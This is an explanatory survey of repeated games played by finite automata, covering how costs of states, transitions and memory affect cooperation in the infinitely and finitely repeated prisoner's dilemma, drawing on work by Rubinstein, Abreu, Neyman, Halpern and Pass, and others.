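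A game with several players may have no Nash equilibrium if a player forgets, as in the penalty taker's game. The 2024 paper proves that even deciding whether a game has one, with some allowance for approximation, is probably harder than any problem in NP. This is because it requires both finding strategies and ruling out every improvement on them, and finding a forgetful player's best reply is already hard. The result holds even for two players with opposed interests, neither of whom is absent-minded. However, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing one decision at a time always exists, and finding one approximately is about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game.

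## What happens when strategies are finite automata and each state has a cost?

In an infinitely repeated game, players repeat one game, called the stage game, with no last period, so each can always respond later to what the other does now. Rubinstein thinks the model fits whenever players expect another period after each one, even if the game eventually ends. It does not fit players who plan around a last period that they know in advance.

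Discounting and the long-run average are two common ways to evaluate an infinite stream of payoffs. With discounting, a payoff in the next period counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1. A stream v₁, v₂, v₃, … is then worth (1 − δ)(v₁ + δv₂ + δ²v₃ + …). The factor 1 − δ puts the total on the same scale as the stage payoffs, so 3 in every period is worth 3. Changing the payoffs in a finite number of periods doesn't affect the long-run average.

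### The folk theorem

Suppose two people repeat the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1, and both follow the grim strategy, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Each gets 3 in every period. A player who defects gets 4 once and at most 1 in every later period, so with discount factor δ their average discounted payoff is at most 4(1 − δ) + δ, or 4 − 3δ. This is no more than 3 if δ is at least 1/3, so sufficiently patient players can sustain mutual cooperation in a Nash equilibrium.

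The same threat can support very different outcomes. Suppose player 1 always cooperates while player 2 repeatedly cooperates twice and then defects once. Player 1 averages 2 and player 2 averages 3⅓. If either departs from this pattern, the other defects for good, and the player who departed then averages 1. Player 1 therefore does better by keeping to the pattern, even though player 2 gets more.

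The folk theorem generalises these examples. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff her opponent can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. In this game it is 1, because she can always defect. Under long-run averages, every mixture of the stage game's outcomes that gives each player at least her minmax payoff is the result of some Nash equilibrium. With discounting, players can come as close as they like in equilibrium to any mixture that gives each of them more than her minmax payoff, if δ is high enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, the possible pairs of average equilibrium payoffs fill the quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1).

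A theory that allows so many outcomes predicts little. Rubinstein also complains that the theorem is about payoffs, whereas understanding a long relationship requires knowing the strategies that sustain it. He hoped to learn more about these strategies by assuming that players prefer simple ones.

### Strategies as machines

A finite automaton, or machine, consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, a rule that gives an action for each state, and a rule that gives the next state based on the current state and the opponent's action. The table describes three machines for the prisoner's dilemma. Each starts in the first state listed.

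| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | Only state | Defect | Same | Same |
| **Grim** | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| | Hostile | Defect | Hostile | Hostile |
| **Tit-for-tat** | Friendly | Cooperate | Friendly | Hostile |
| | Hostile | Defect | Friendly | Hostile |

The automata for grim and tit-for-tat differ in one transition. Grim never leaves the hostile state, while tit-for-tat returns to the friendly state as soon as the opponent cooperates.

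Rubinstein pairs a four-state machine (p₀ to p₃) with a two-state machine (q₀ and q₁). The first cooperates in p₀ until the opponent defects, then defects for three periods and returns to p₀. The second cooperates in q₀ until the opponent cooperates, then defects in q₁ until the opponent defects, and then returns to q₀.

| Period | First machine | Second machine | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p₀, cooperates | q₀, cooperates | 3, 3 |
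| 2 | p₀, cooperates | q₁, defects | 0, 4 |
| 3 | p₁, defects | q₁, defects | 1, 1 |
| 4 | p₂, defects | q₀, cooperates | 4, 0 |
| 5 | p₃, defects | q₀, cooperates | 4, 0 |

In period 6 the machines are back in p₀ and q₀, so the same five periods repeat for ever. The first player averages 12/5 = 2.4 and the second 8/5 = 1.6.

Two finite machines playing each other always end up in a cycle. These two have only 4 × 2 = 8 possible pairs of states, so some pair must recur within nine periods, and play repeats from then on. A strategy such as "cooperate, defect once, cooperate, defect twice, cooperate, defect three times, and so on" never settles into a cycle, so no finite machine can carry it out.

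In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, Neyman gives a way to count the states a strategy needs. The smallest automaton that plays a strategy has one state for each different way the strategy can continue after some history. Tit-for-tat needs two states, because after any history it either cooperates or defects next, and from then on copies the opponent's previous move.

Restricting players to finite machines does not weaken the folk theorem. To support a repeating pattern, a player needs one state for each period of the pattern and one more for punishment. The unequal arrangement above takes four states.

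### Adding a preference for fewer states

In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) imagined that each player chooses a machine before the game starts, and the machines then play without further decisions. Players pay a small fee in every period for each state of their machine, whether or not the machine uses it. To keep the model simple, he made the fee so small that it only breaks ties, so a player prefers the machine with the fewest states among those that earn the highest payoff.

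A pair of grim machines is no longer an equilibrium. Both players cooperate in every period, so neither ever enters the hostile state. Either could save the cost of that state by switching to a one-state machine that always cooperates, and still get 3 per period. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. So does any other pair that cooperates from the first period on, because each player could always cooperate with one state, and her opponent would then gain by always defecting.

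Rubinstein compares this to institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use. A threat can be part of an equilibrium only if the players use the states that carry it out.

The players can do this by defecting at the start. Suppose each uses a machine that begins by defecting and switches to cooperation once the opponent also defects. If the opponent defects while it is cooperating, the machine returns to its initial state. Two such machines defect in period 1 and cooperate from then on.

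- A player who defects during the cooperative phase gets 4 and then, after her opponent returns to the start, 1. She would have got 3 in both periods. She loses if 4 + δ is less than 3 + 3δ, which means that δ is above 1/2.
- A player who uses one state and always cooperates gets 0 for ever, because her opponent keeps waiting for her to defect.
- A player who uses one state and always defects gets 1 and 4 in turn. When δ is 0.9, this is worth about 2.42, and the two-state machine is worth 2.8.

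The pair is therefore an equilibrium when δ is above 1/2 and the number of states only breaks ties between equal payoffs. It is still an equilibrium if each state has a small enough cost that is subtracted from the payoff. When δ is 0.9, the second state is worth having as long as it costs less than about 0.38 per period.

The opening defection shows that both players can punish. After period 1, they need the defecting state only if somebody deviates. Rubinstein's 1986 paper therefore uses a stricter condition, under which a player must also not want to change her machine at any later stage of the game. The arrangement fails this condition because each player would drop the defecting state in period 2.

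Under this condition, players can punish only with states they use repeatedly. Suppose they alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, with two states each. A player who defects when she should cooperate gets 4 instead of 3. At worst, her opponent defects in the next period, which he was going to do anyway. Rubinstein proves that longer cycles of mutual cooperation and mutual defection fail too, so constant defection is the only symmetric pattern left.

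The players can still take turns giving. In her giving state, a player cooperates and then moves to her receiving state whatever her opponent does. In her receiving state, she defects, and she returns to giving only if her opponent has cooperated. One player starts by giving and the other by receiving, so each alternates between payoffs of 0 and 4. A player who refuses to give gets 1 instead of 0, but her opponent stays in the receiving state, so she gets no gift. Neither player can drop the receiving state, because she uses it both to collect gifts and to enforce them. The players average 2 each, compared with 3 if they could sustain mutual cooperation.

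### Why play stays on one diagonal

*The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) returns to ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses her machine once and for all. It shows that the preference for fewer states still severely restricts what the players can do. The proof in Rubinstein's book has three steps.

1. **Both machines have the same number of states.** Suppose player 1's machine has m states. How it will respond from now on depends only on its current state, so player 2 has a best plan that gives one action for each of the m states. She can carry out this plan with m states of her own, one for each of player 1's. Since she prefers fewer states, she never uses more than m. The same argument applies to player 1, so the numbers are equal.
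2. **The players' actions match one to one.** Suppose that player 2 takes the same action in two periods in which player 1 takes different actions. Player 1's machine must then be in two different states. In the plan from step 1, player 2 has a separate state for each of them, but both give the same action. She can merge the two and let player 1's action determine which state comes next. This gives her the same payoff with m − 1 states, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.
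3. **Play consists of an introduction and a cycle.** Take the first period in which either machine returns to an earlier state, and suppose it is player 1's. She repeats her earlier action, so by step 2 player 2 does too. Player 1's machine therefore moves to the same next state as before, and goes on repeating itself. It has already been through all m of its states, because she would have dropped any that she did not use. Player 2's machine has also been through m different states, so it too must return to an earlier one in this period. If the two machines returned to different points, one player would have two states with the same future, and could drop one. So they return to the same point.

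The players go through some states once, in an introductory phase, and then repeat the remaining states in a fixed order forever. Knowing either player's state is always enough to know the other's.

Rubinstein explains the second step with two paratroopers. One has to jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second can avoid counting by watching the first and jumping right after him. Similarly, suppose two players cooperate for two periods, then player 2 alone defects, then player 1 alone defects, and the pattern repeats. Player 1 cooperates three times in a row, but she can do this with one state instead of three by cooperating until player 2 defects and then defecting herself. The players can support this pattern with threats in an ordinary repeated game, but not when states have a cost.

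In the prisoner's dilemma, the one-to-one match means that the outcomes all lie on one diagonal of the payoff table. If the players ever cooperate in the same period, then in every period they either both cooperate or both defect. Otherwise, exactly one of them cooperates in each period, or both always defect.

Rubinstein's four-state and two-state machines break all three rules. The arrangement in which the players average 2 and 3⅓ is also ruled out, because player 1 cooperates whether player 2 cooperates or defects. *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium* (Hernández and Solan, 2014) plots the result for the payoffs used here. Only two line segments remain of the four-sided region that the folk theorem allows, one from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and the other from (1, 3) to (3, 1).

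Rubinstein and Abreu call this a "striking discontinuity", because the preference for fewer states has this effect even when it only breaks ties. The preference rules out most unequal outcomes, but it doesn't determine how much the players cooperate. Always defecting is still an equilibrium. If the players are patient enough, so is a cycle with any number of periods of mutual cooperation and any number of mutual defection.

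### Two names for the same action

The restriction to one diagonal depends on how the modeller lists the actions. Suppose each player has two ways to cooperate, say by post or in person, and two ways to defect, and that payoffs don't depend on which way a player uses. The players can then match the first form of cooperation with itself, the first form of defection with itself, and each player's second form of cooperation with the other's second form of defection. Every action still has exactly one partner, but all four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma can now occur in the same cycle.

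Hernández and Solan generalize Rubinstein and Abreu's theorem to games with any number of actions. In their version, players can reach any mixture of matched outcomes that gives each of them more than her minmax payoff. If each action has two names, this includes every pair of average payoffs inside the folk theorem's region, such as 2 and 3⅓. Player 1 then cooperates in person when player 2 cooperates in person, and by post when player 2 defects in the second way.

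In his book, Rubinstein asks readers to consider whether this makes sense. It does if the names mark a real difference that both players can observe, because a second way of cooperating then lets a player keep her place in the cycle without using an extra state. But almost any action in real life can be done in several ways, so the restriction to one diagonal should not be taken as a prediction about people who can vary how they act.

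### Should a player drop a threat that works?

A grim player drops her hostile state because her opponent is cooperating anyway, but her opponent would then gain by defecting. Chen (2010), in *Bounded Rationality, Strategy Simplification, and Equilibrium*, suggests that a careful player would consider this before simplifying her machine. In a lean equilibrium, the machines are a Nash equilibrium in payoffs alone, and neither player can simplify her machine without destroying that equilibrium.

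A pair of grim machines passes this test. Any simpler machine has one state, and it must always cooperate to be a best reply to grim. The opponent would then do better by always defecting, so the simplification would break the equilibrium. Every equilibrium of Rubinstein and Abreu's kind is also lean, and Chen's condition also allows others.

Which condition is better depends on what the players can see. In Rubinstein's model they choose their machines at the same time, so a player who simplifies hers by dropping a threat loses nothing, because her opponent cannot respond to a change he doesn't know about. Chen's condition makes more sense if others can observe the rules and revise their own, as when a company publishes its returns policy or a country cuts its army.

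### Paying for attention

Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram argued that monitoring the opponent is also costly, and in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity* (1990) they measured a machine's complexity by its transitions between states as well as its number of states. A state needs only one transition if the machine moves to the same next state whatever the opponent does, but two or more if the next state depends on the opponent's action.

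If players care first about payoffs, then about the number of states, and then about the number of transitions, the pair of machines that defect once and then cooperate is no longer an equilibrium. In the cooperating state, each machine has one transition for when its opponent cooperates and another for when its opponent defects, and play never uses the second. A player can drop that transition and stay in the cooperating state whatever her opponent does, but then her opponent can defect without punishment.

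In any equilibrium, each machine likewise has exactly one transition per state, so neither player responds to the other's actions. With no rewards or punishments, each player must choose a best reply in every period. Equilibrium play can therefore only be a sequence of Nash equilibria of the stage game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players always defect.

A different kind of penalty can have the opposite effect. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoners dilemma with information*, Ho simulated a population of machines that evolved by competing in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Cooperation emerged from a hostile start. It broke down when larger machines were penalized, but survived when the penalty rose with how often a machine changed state. Two players who settle into mutual cooperation rarely change state, so this penalty has little effect on them.

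Rubinstein counts this sensitivity as a merit, because the measure of complexity should describe what is difficult for the player, which varies by situation. But the sensitivity also means that a researcher has to find out what is difficult before predicting anything.

### When players move in turn

The results so far assume that players move at the same time and see each other's actions. Piccione and Rubinstein study stage games with several moves in *Finite automata play a repeated extensive game* (1993). An example in Rubinstein's book can be read as a story about an investor and a trustee.

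| | Investor's payoff | Trustee's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor keeps her money** | 2 | 0 |
| **Investor invests, trustee shares** | 3 | 1 |
| **Investor invests, trustee keeps everything** | 1 | 3 |

In an ordinary repeated game, the investor can invest in every period and threaten to stop for good if the trustee ever keeps everything. A trustee who keeps everything gets 3 once and then 0, so a patient trustee shares.

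This breaks down when states have a cost. By the same one-to-one matching as before, the trustee must in equilibrium either always share when she has the chance or never share. Suppose she always shares. When the investor keeps her money, the trustee has no move, so nobody sees what the trustee would have done. The trustee can therefore use a single state in which she always shares. By step 1, the investor also has one state, and must always invest. But then the trustee could keep everything in every period and the investor would still invest, so this is not an equilibrium.

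An introduction does not help here. The investor could begin by withholding her money to show that she can, but the trustee would still need only one state, so a second state would not be worth its cost to the investor. In the only equilibrium, the investor keeps her money in every period because the trustee would not share. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that if the players of the stage game move in turn and see all earlier moves, then in any equilibrium with costly states they repeat the same Nash equilibrium of the stage game forever.

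If each player could also see what the other had planned to do, investing and sharing would be possible again. The model with simultaneous moves and the model with moves in turn look equivalent, but they lead to opposite conclusions about trust, entirely because players can observe different things in each.

### Which machines would survive in a population?

Suppose machines meet in a large population and those with higher payoffs multiply. In *Evolutionary Stability in Repeated Games Played by Finite Automata*, Binmore and Samuelson studied which populations resist small numbers of mutants, or newcomers with different machines. They kept the assumption that the number of states matters only when payoffs are equal, and adjusted the usual definition of evolutionary stability to suit such games. They found that only utilitarian outcomes, those with the highest total payoff, survive. In the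 prisoner's dilemma, this is mutual cooperation in the long run. One population that survives consists entirely of tat-for-tit machines, which defect until the opponent defects, then cooperate until the opponent defects again. When two of these machines meet, both defect once and then cooperate.

A population that always defects is vulnerable to a small share ε of grim mutants when payoffs are long-run averages. Against a defector, a grim player loses once and then defects, for an average of 1. Against another grim player she averages 3. The mutants therefore average 1 + 2ε, while the defectors average 1. The mutants need a second state, but the number of states matters only when average payoffs are equal, so the mutants still do better.

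If each state has a positive cost c, however small, the mutants gain only if 2ε is more than c, so a very small group of them dies out. Cooper (1996) shows in *Supergames played by finite automata with finite costs of complexity* that a folk theorem then replaces Binmore and Samuelson's result, and many outcomes are stable again.

van Veelen and García (2019), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, extend Cooper's theorem to games with discounting. They also find that always defecting resists any group of mutants below a certain size, whereas every more cooperative equilibrium is open to what they call indirect invasion. In a grim population, for instance, players who always cooperate do just as well and save the cost of a state. As they spread, they make it profitable to defect. Cooperation can still be common on average, because populations keep moving between the two kinds of behaviour. What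 survives therefore depends on whether states are almost free or completely free, which no experiment could measure directly.

### Costly memory and hidden machines

If the number of states matters only for breaking ties between equal payoffs, a player would add a thousand states to raise her payoff by a cent. Hernández and Solan instead subtract a cost c for each state from the long-run average payoff. They also allow mixed automata, in which a player chooses at random among machines of the same size. They study equilibria as c approaches zero and require each machine's total cost to approach zero too. Under these assumptions the folk theorem holds again, so every mixture of outcomes that gives each player more than her minmax payoff is possible.

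Their players go through three phases:

- In the punishment phase, both defect for many periods, which shows that they can.
- In the babbling phase, they play a long fixed sequence of actions that has no other purpose.
- In the regular phase, they repeat the pattern that gives them the payoffs they want, using states from the babbling phase again.

Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who exchange threats, make small talk and then get down to business. The long sequence already requires a large machine, and the regular phase needs no extra states. The players therefore avoid the one-to-one match, which depends on saving a state.

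Reusing states creates a weakness, because a reused state has to accept two different actions from the opponent, one from the babbling phase and one from the regular phase. An opponent who knew which states were reused could choose whichever action gave her the higher payoff and escape punishment. Because the players pick their machines at random, she doesn't know, and a wrong guess leads to a long punishment. She could find out with a big enough machine, but that machine would cost more than she could gain.

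Both changes are necessary. If memory has a small cost but players cannot randomise, only the one-to-one patterns remain. If players can randomise but memory is free, some new payoffs become possible, but Hernández and Solan do not know exactly which.

Abreu and Rubinstein had objected to random choices because randomising is itself complicated. Hernández and Solan answer with an example in which employers train their staff. Longer training, like a larger machine, prepares a salesperson for more situations and costs more. She meets buyers from many firms, each trained differently, so her opponent's machine is random from her point of view even though no buyer randomises. The employer can put unlimited thought into designing the training, which the salesperson only has to follow.

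This interpretation explains the randomness well, but the equilibrium is harder to believe. It requires both firms to teach their staff a long, pointless sequence of actions and to hide the useful part of the training inside that sequence.

### How hard is it to choose the best machine?

A player in these models has to find the machine that best balances payoff against complexity. This is more complicated than finding a best strategy in the ordinary repeated game, where only payoff matters. It seems odd to assume that someone who has to keep the number of states small can solve this problem.

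Sometimes the problem is easy. Against a single known machine, the highest long-run average comes from the best simple cycle, which is a path through the machine's states that returns to its start without visiting any state twice. Against tit-for-tat there are only three:

- Always cooperate, which keeps the opponent friendly and pays 3.
- Defect and cooperate in turn, which pays 4 and 0, an average of 2.
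- Always defect, which keeps the opponent hostile and pays 1.

Cooperation is best. A computer can do the same for much larger machines in reasonable time.

Chen lists studies showing that small changes make the problem hard. Itzhak Gilboa showed that finding a best reply becomes NP-hard when the number of opponents is not fixed. Elchanan Ben-Porath showed that it is hard even against one opponent, if she picks her machine at random from several. This result also applies to the situation that Hernández and Solan's players face. Christos Papadimitriou found that the problem is also hard if the player's own machine may have only a limited number of states. Limiting memory therefore makes choosing a machine harder, even though it leaves fewer machines to choose from.

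Rubinstein said in 1986 that he was modelling only the cost of operating a rule, not the cost of finding the best one. His book defends this separation by arguing that people often make complicated calculations about how to instruct "lower level agents", taking into account what those agents can manage. The agents may be employees or people's own future selves. A general, for example, may spend weeks on a plan because it has to be simple enough for the soldiers to remember.

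His reply works for an organisation that writes rules for its staff, and for a person who thinks carefully once and then relies on habit, as long as she doesn't reconsider. Rubinstein admits that the model would be uninteresting if players could change machines freely in every period, because they would need only one state at a time. They would instead have to remember past play when choosing the next machine.

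The equilibrium analysis is less convincing for two people who meet regularly but never plan their strategies. They might still arrive at good automata by trial and error or by copying others, but then the evolutionary results matter more than the equilibrium, and those results depend on how the model assigns costs to states.

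## Can a limit on memory produce cooperation when the last round is known?

Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 4 and 1 exactly ten times, and both know it. In round 10 their choices can't affect any later round, so both defect. Since they will defect in round 10 whatever happens before it, nobody can reward cooperation in round 9, so both defect there too. The same argument applies to each earlier round back to round 1, and each player ends up with 10 points instead of the 30 they would get by always cooperating.

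Threats cannot sustain cooperation, even threats that a player would not want to carry out. If cooperation were possible in a Nash equilibrium, there would be a last round in which somebody might cooperate. She would gain 1 by defecting in that round instead, and she would lose nothing later, because she could defect in every remaining round and get at least 1 each time. John Nash seems to have been the first to make this argument, in a letter that Merrill Flood quoted in 1952. Game theorists call the result a finite-horizon paradox because real people often cooperate in such games. The centipede game raises the same problem.

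The argument assumes that players can use any strategy, however complicated. Neyman remarks that in a game of 100 rounds, the number of strategies has more digits than all the world's books have letters. Several economists and computer scientists have asked what happens when players can use only simpler strategies.

### When it costs something to count

Rubinstein studies a game in which the only difficulty is counting. In each of T periods, two players decide at the same time whether to stop or continue. The game ends as soon as either stops, and payoffs add up over the periods.

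| | Opponent continues | Opponent stops |
|---|---|---|
| **She continues** | 3, and the game goes on | 0 |
| **She stops** | 5 | 1 |

If T is 11 and nobody ever stops, each player gets 33. But a player whose opponent never stops does best to stop in period 11 and get 30 + 5 = 35. Her opponent would then get 30, but could get 32 by stopping in period 10 instead. This undercutting continues until both stop in period 1 and get 1 each, which is the only equilibrium outcome.

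Suppose that the players choose finite automata and that each state lowers a player's payoff by c. A machine that never stops needs one state, while a machine that stops in period 11 needs eleven, one for each period up to that point. Stopping in period 11 gains 2 but loses 10c for the extra states, so never stopping is an equilibrium if c is at least 0.2. For a game of T periods, the threshold is 2/(T − 1). With 101 periods it is 0.02, which is small compared with the 303 that each player earns by continuing to the end.

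If c is lower, one player finds it worthwhile to count to 11, the other then counts to 10, and the undercutting starts again. Each further undercut needs fewer states, because the machine stops earlier. Stopping at once is an equilibrium for any c, so a high enough c makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

The result is similar if extra states don't reduce a player's payoff but each player can have only a fixed number of them. If the limit is ten states or fewer, nobody can wait for period 11, and never stopping is an equilibrium. If the limit is eleven, the only equilibrium is to stop at once. According to *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, tit-for-tat is also an equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma of n rounds if machines must have at least two states and fewer than n. The only profitable way to cheat a tit-for-tat player is to defect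 for the first time in the last round, and a machine needs n states to do that.

In an infinitely repeated game, a cost per state works against cooperation, because a player needs an extra state to punish defectors. In the stopping game, she needs extra states only to find the right moment to cheat. In *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*, Muhammad and Joseph (2026) calculate the highest cost at which cooperation can last when players subtract the cost of their states from their long-run average payoff. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, lasting mutual cooperation is possible only if a state costs at most 0.5. At that cost, two machines that defect once and then cooperate earn 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2 each. A player who always defects against such a machine gets 1 and 4 in turn, and also nets 2.5 − 0.5 = 2. If states cost any more, she prefers to defect.

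### Keeping the other player's memory busy

Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) shows that cooperation is possible even when machines have far more states than the game has rounds, and so could count to the last one. Choose any whole number k. If the number of rounds T is large enough, and each player's limit on states is between T^(1/k) and T^k, there is a mixed-strategy equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. For example, suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round, k is 3 and T is 1,000. The limit on states can then be anywhere between 10 and a billion, and each player averages at least 2⅔, provided that 1,000 rounds are enough, which the theorem does not establish.

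Rubinstein explains the idea by adding messages to the stopping game. Let T be 11 again, and let each player have 102 free states and her own list of 100 words. In period 1, each player sends a word that she picked at random from her list. In every later period, she has to repeat the other player's word, and the other player stops the game if she fails. A machine that can do this needs all 102 states: one to send its own word, 100 to repeat whichever word it receives, and one to stop.

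Suppose a player wants to stop in period 11 if she receives one particular word. She then needs nine states to repeat this word, one for each period from 2 to 10, instead of one. To free eight states, she has to give up the ability to repeat eight other words.

- With probability 1/100, she receives the word she prepared for and gains 2.
- With probability 8/100, she receives a word that she can no longer repeat. The best she can do is stop in period 2, for a total of 8 instead of 33.

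On average she gains 0.02 and loses 2. She has plenty of states to count to eleven, but not enough to also respond to every word. If the players had more states, a longer list of words would use them up.

The prisoner's dilemma has no words, so Neyman's players send messages through their moves. The Illinois slides outline a version by the computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis:

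1. In the first d rounds, each player plays a random string of moves, which they call her "business card".
2. For another d rounds, they even out any difference in payoffs that this caused.
3. They cooperate for a number of rounds and then play a string that combines the two cards, with one move where the cards agree and the other where they differ. They repeat this step until the game ends. Both make the same moves, so neither gets ahead.
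4. If anyone makes a wrong move, the other defects for the rest of the game.

A short opening can use up a very large memory, because the number of possible sequences of moves doubles with each additional move. Twenty moves allow more than a million sequences. In a long game, the opening rounds barely affect the average payoff.

### How much memory is too much?

Cooperation can disappear if the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Halpern's *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008) reports a 1994 result by Papadimitriou and Yannakakis that if both players can use at least 2^(n−1) states in a game of n rounds, they defect in every round of every equilibrium. For ten rounds, that is only 512 states. A machine with that many states can carry out a best reply to any strategy. The opening messages cannot prevent this, because a string that used up 2^(n−1) states would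 be about as long as the game.

The other result needs only one player to have limited memory. For any small number ε, if one player has fewer than 2^(cn) states in a game of n rounds, where c = ε/(12(1 + ε)), and n is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which both players average more than 3 − ε per round. For ε = 0.1, the limit is about 190 states in a game of 1,000 rounds and about 6 × 10²² in a game of 10,000.

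The stopping game shows why a limit on one player can be enough to produce cooperation. Suppose that one player cannot count beyond 9, while the other can count without limit and plans to stop in period 11. The first player gets 30 if she never stops. Her best alternative is to stop in period 9 and get 24 + 5 = 29, so she continues. The second player gets 35 because the first does not stop before her.

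Neyman extended his theorem to other two-player games in *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998). Suppose both players have at least as many states as there are rounds, and the limit on one of them grows more slowly than exponentially in the number of rounds. As the number of rounds grows, the set of equilibrium payoffs then approaches the set of all feasible payoffs that give each player at least her minmax payoff. Limited memory thus restores the folk theorem, along with the problem that so many outcomes are possible.

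Muhammad and Joseph note that in 1986 Nimrod Megiddo and Avi Wigderson extended Neyman's result to Turing machines of limited size. Turing machines are a general model of a computer, so the result does not depend on the simplicity of finite automata.

Neyman's theorem is less convincing as an account of why people cooperate. Rubinstein finds it artificial for players to use their moves as a code. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that this kind of cooperation collapses if there is any noise, because the players have to follow a pattern so complicated that it takes all their computing power, and a single accidental move would trigger defection. Neyman presents the theorem as a way to justify cooperation without giving up strict payoff maximisation, and it succeeds in that.

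### When does a larger machine win?

When players have opposite interests, extra memory usually does not let a player exploit patterns in her opponent's moves, as Ben-Porath (1993) shows in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*. If both players' machines grow without limit, and the size of the larger one is at most a fixed power of the size of the smaller one, the average payoff approaches the value of the game played once. That value is zero in matching pennies, where one player wins 1 and the other loses 1 in each round.

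Suppose one player's machine has 1,000 states and the other's has a million. Before the game, the first player tosses a coin 1,000 times, and her machine plays the results over and over. Whenever this sequence restarts, the larger machine is in one of its million states. From any given state, its chance of winning 60 per cent of the next 1,000 rounds is at most about two in a billion. The chance that any of the million states does this well is therefore at most about 0.2 per cent.

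The larger machine wins if it is exponentially larger. In a proof that Neyman gives, it guesses the opponent's next n moves at random, where n is the number of the opponent's states, and plays to beat them. If a guess is wrong, it tries another. After n correct guesses, the opponent's machine must have returned to an earlier state. If the larger machine then repeats the moves it has made since the opponent was last in that state, the opponent repeats its moves too, and the larger machine wins every round from then on. With enough states to keep trying, it almost always succeeds.

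This result also matters for cooperation because it limits how severely a player can punish a defector. She cannot push the defector's payoff much below the minmax payoff unless her machine is exponentially larger than the defector's.

### Charging for memory

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) take account of computation in general. In their games, players choose programs, and their payoffs depend on how much computation the programs do. Suppose you can win $2 by saying correctly whether a long number is prime, lose $1,000 if you are wrong, or take $1 and say nothing. Under standard theory, you should work out the answer, however long the number is. Most people would take the $1, because an extra dollar isn't worth the effort of working it out.

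A penalty for using memory can explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma with N rounds. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each −3, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets −5. Payoffs in round m are multiplied by δ^m. Any program that uses memory lowers its player's payoff by at least α. Tit-for-tat avoids this penalty because it needs only the opponent's last move, which the program receives as an input.

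The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, but this requires keeping track of the round number. Defecting gains the player 2 in round N, which is worth 2δ^N after discounting. If the penalty α for tracking the round is at least 2δ^N, she gains nothing overall by defecting. When δ is 0.9, this threshold is about 0.24 for 20 rounds and 0.01 for 50.

A player without memory could also defect at random and hope to hit the last round. But her first defection is at least as likely to come one round earlier, and then her opponent punishes her. Halpern and Pass show that defecting at random lowers her average payoff when δ is above 0.5 and the game has more than two rounds. So it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat, and a much simpler one than Neyman's. If using memory reduces only one player's payoff, she still plays tit-for-tat, while the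 other cooperates until the last round and then defects.

Halpern and Pass suggest testing the explanation by showing players how many rounds remain, as lap counters do for competitive swimmers. If people then behave differently, remembering the round number probably takes effort. The model predicts a large difference, because when both players can see the round number without having to remember it, the argument from the last round applies again and both defect throughout.

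The explanation assumes that tit-for-tat carries no memory penalty. As a finite automaton, tit-for-tat has two states, and penalizing the second undermines cooperation, as a penalty on automaton size did in Ho's simulations. Whether a penalty on memory helps or hurts cooperation therefore depends on whether it applies mainly to counting rounds or to remembering to retaliate.

Halpern and Pass also point to the success of tit-for-tat in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments. Nachbar, in *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, shows that cooperation did well in Axelrod's evolutionary simulation because the simulation allowed only certain strategies. In Nachbar's own simulations of the finite game, defectors eventually eliminate cooperation, although partial cooperation can last a long time.

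A theory with costs of computation can also explain too much. Halpern and Pass acknowledge that one can turn any strategies that a computer can carry out into an equilibrium by assigning high enough costs to all the others. With other costs, a game may have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that choosing at random costs more than always playing the same move. Neither player will then randomise, because some fixed move does at least as well against any strategy and costs less. But two players who each stick to a fixed move are never in equilibrium, since at least one of them could win by switching. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists under certain conditions, the main one being that randomising has no cost.

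### Ignoring small gains

Roy Radner's approach, from the 1970s, uses ε-equilibrium instead of machines. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing her strategy. The idea is that people need a good enough reason to change how they usually behave.

In the stopping game, a player whose opponent never stops can gain at most 2 by stopping, however long the game is, so never stopping is an ε-equilibrium if ε is at least 2. In a 100-round prisoner's dilemma where both players cooperate until someone defects, a player can gain only 1 on top of 300 by defecting. If players ignore gains this small, neither defects in the last round, and the backward argument never starts.

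Halpern and Pass show that subtracting slightly more than ε from a player's payoff for switching strategies turns an ε-equilibrium into an exact equilibrium. They think this makes most sense when the recommended strategy is available for free, for example as a program on a website, and players would have to write any other program themselves.

Rubinstein objects that the same ε supports cooperation for every T, including T = 1. When T = 1, the stopping game is a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which stopping is dominant, yet with ε = 2 continuing is still an ε-equilibrium. One could avoid this by measuring the gain from deviating as a share of what players earn by continuing. The gain of 2 is 67 per cent of those earnings when T = 1 and 6 per cent when T = 11. This would allow cooperation only in longer games, but the modeller would still have to say how large a gain people ignore.

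### Rubinstein's own view

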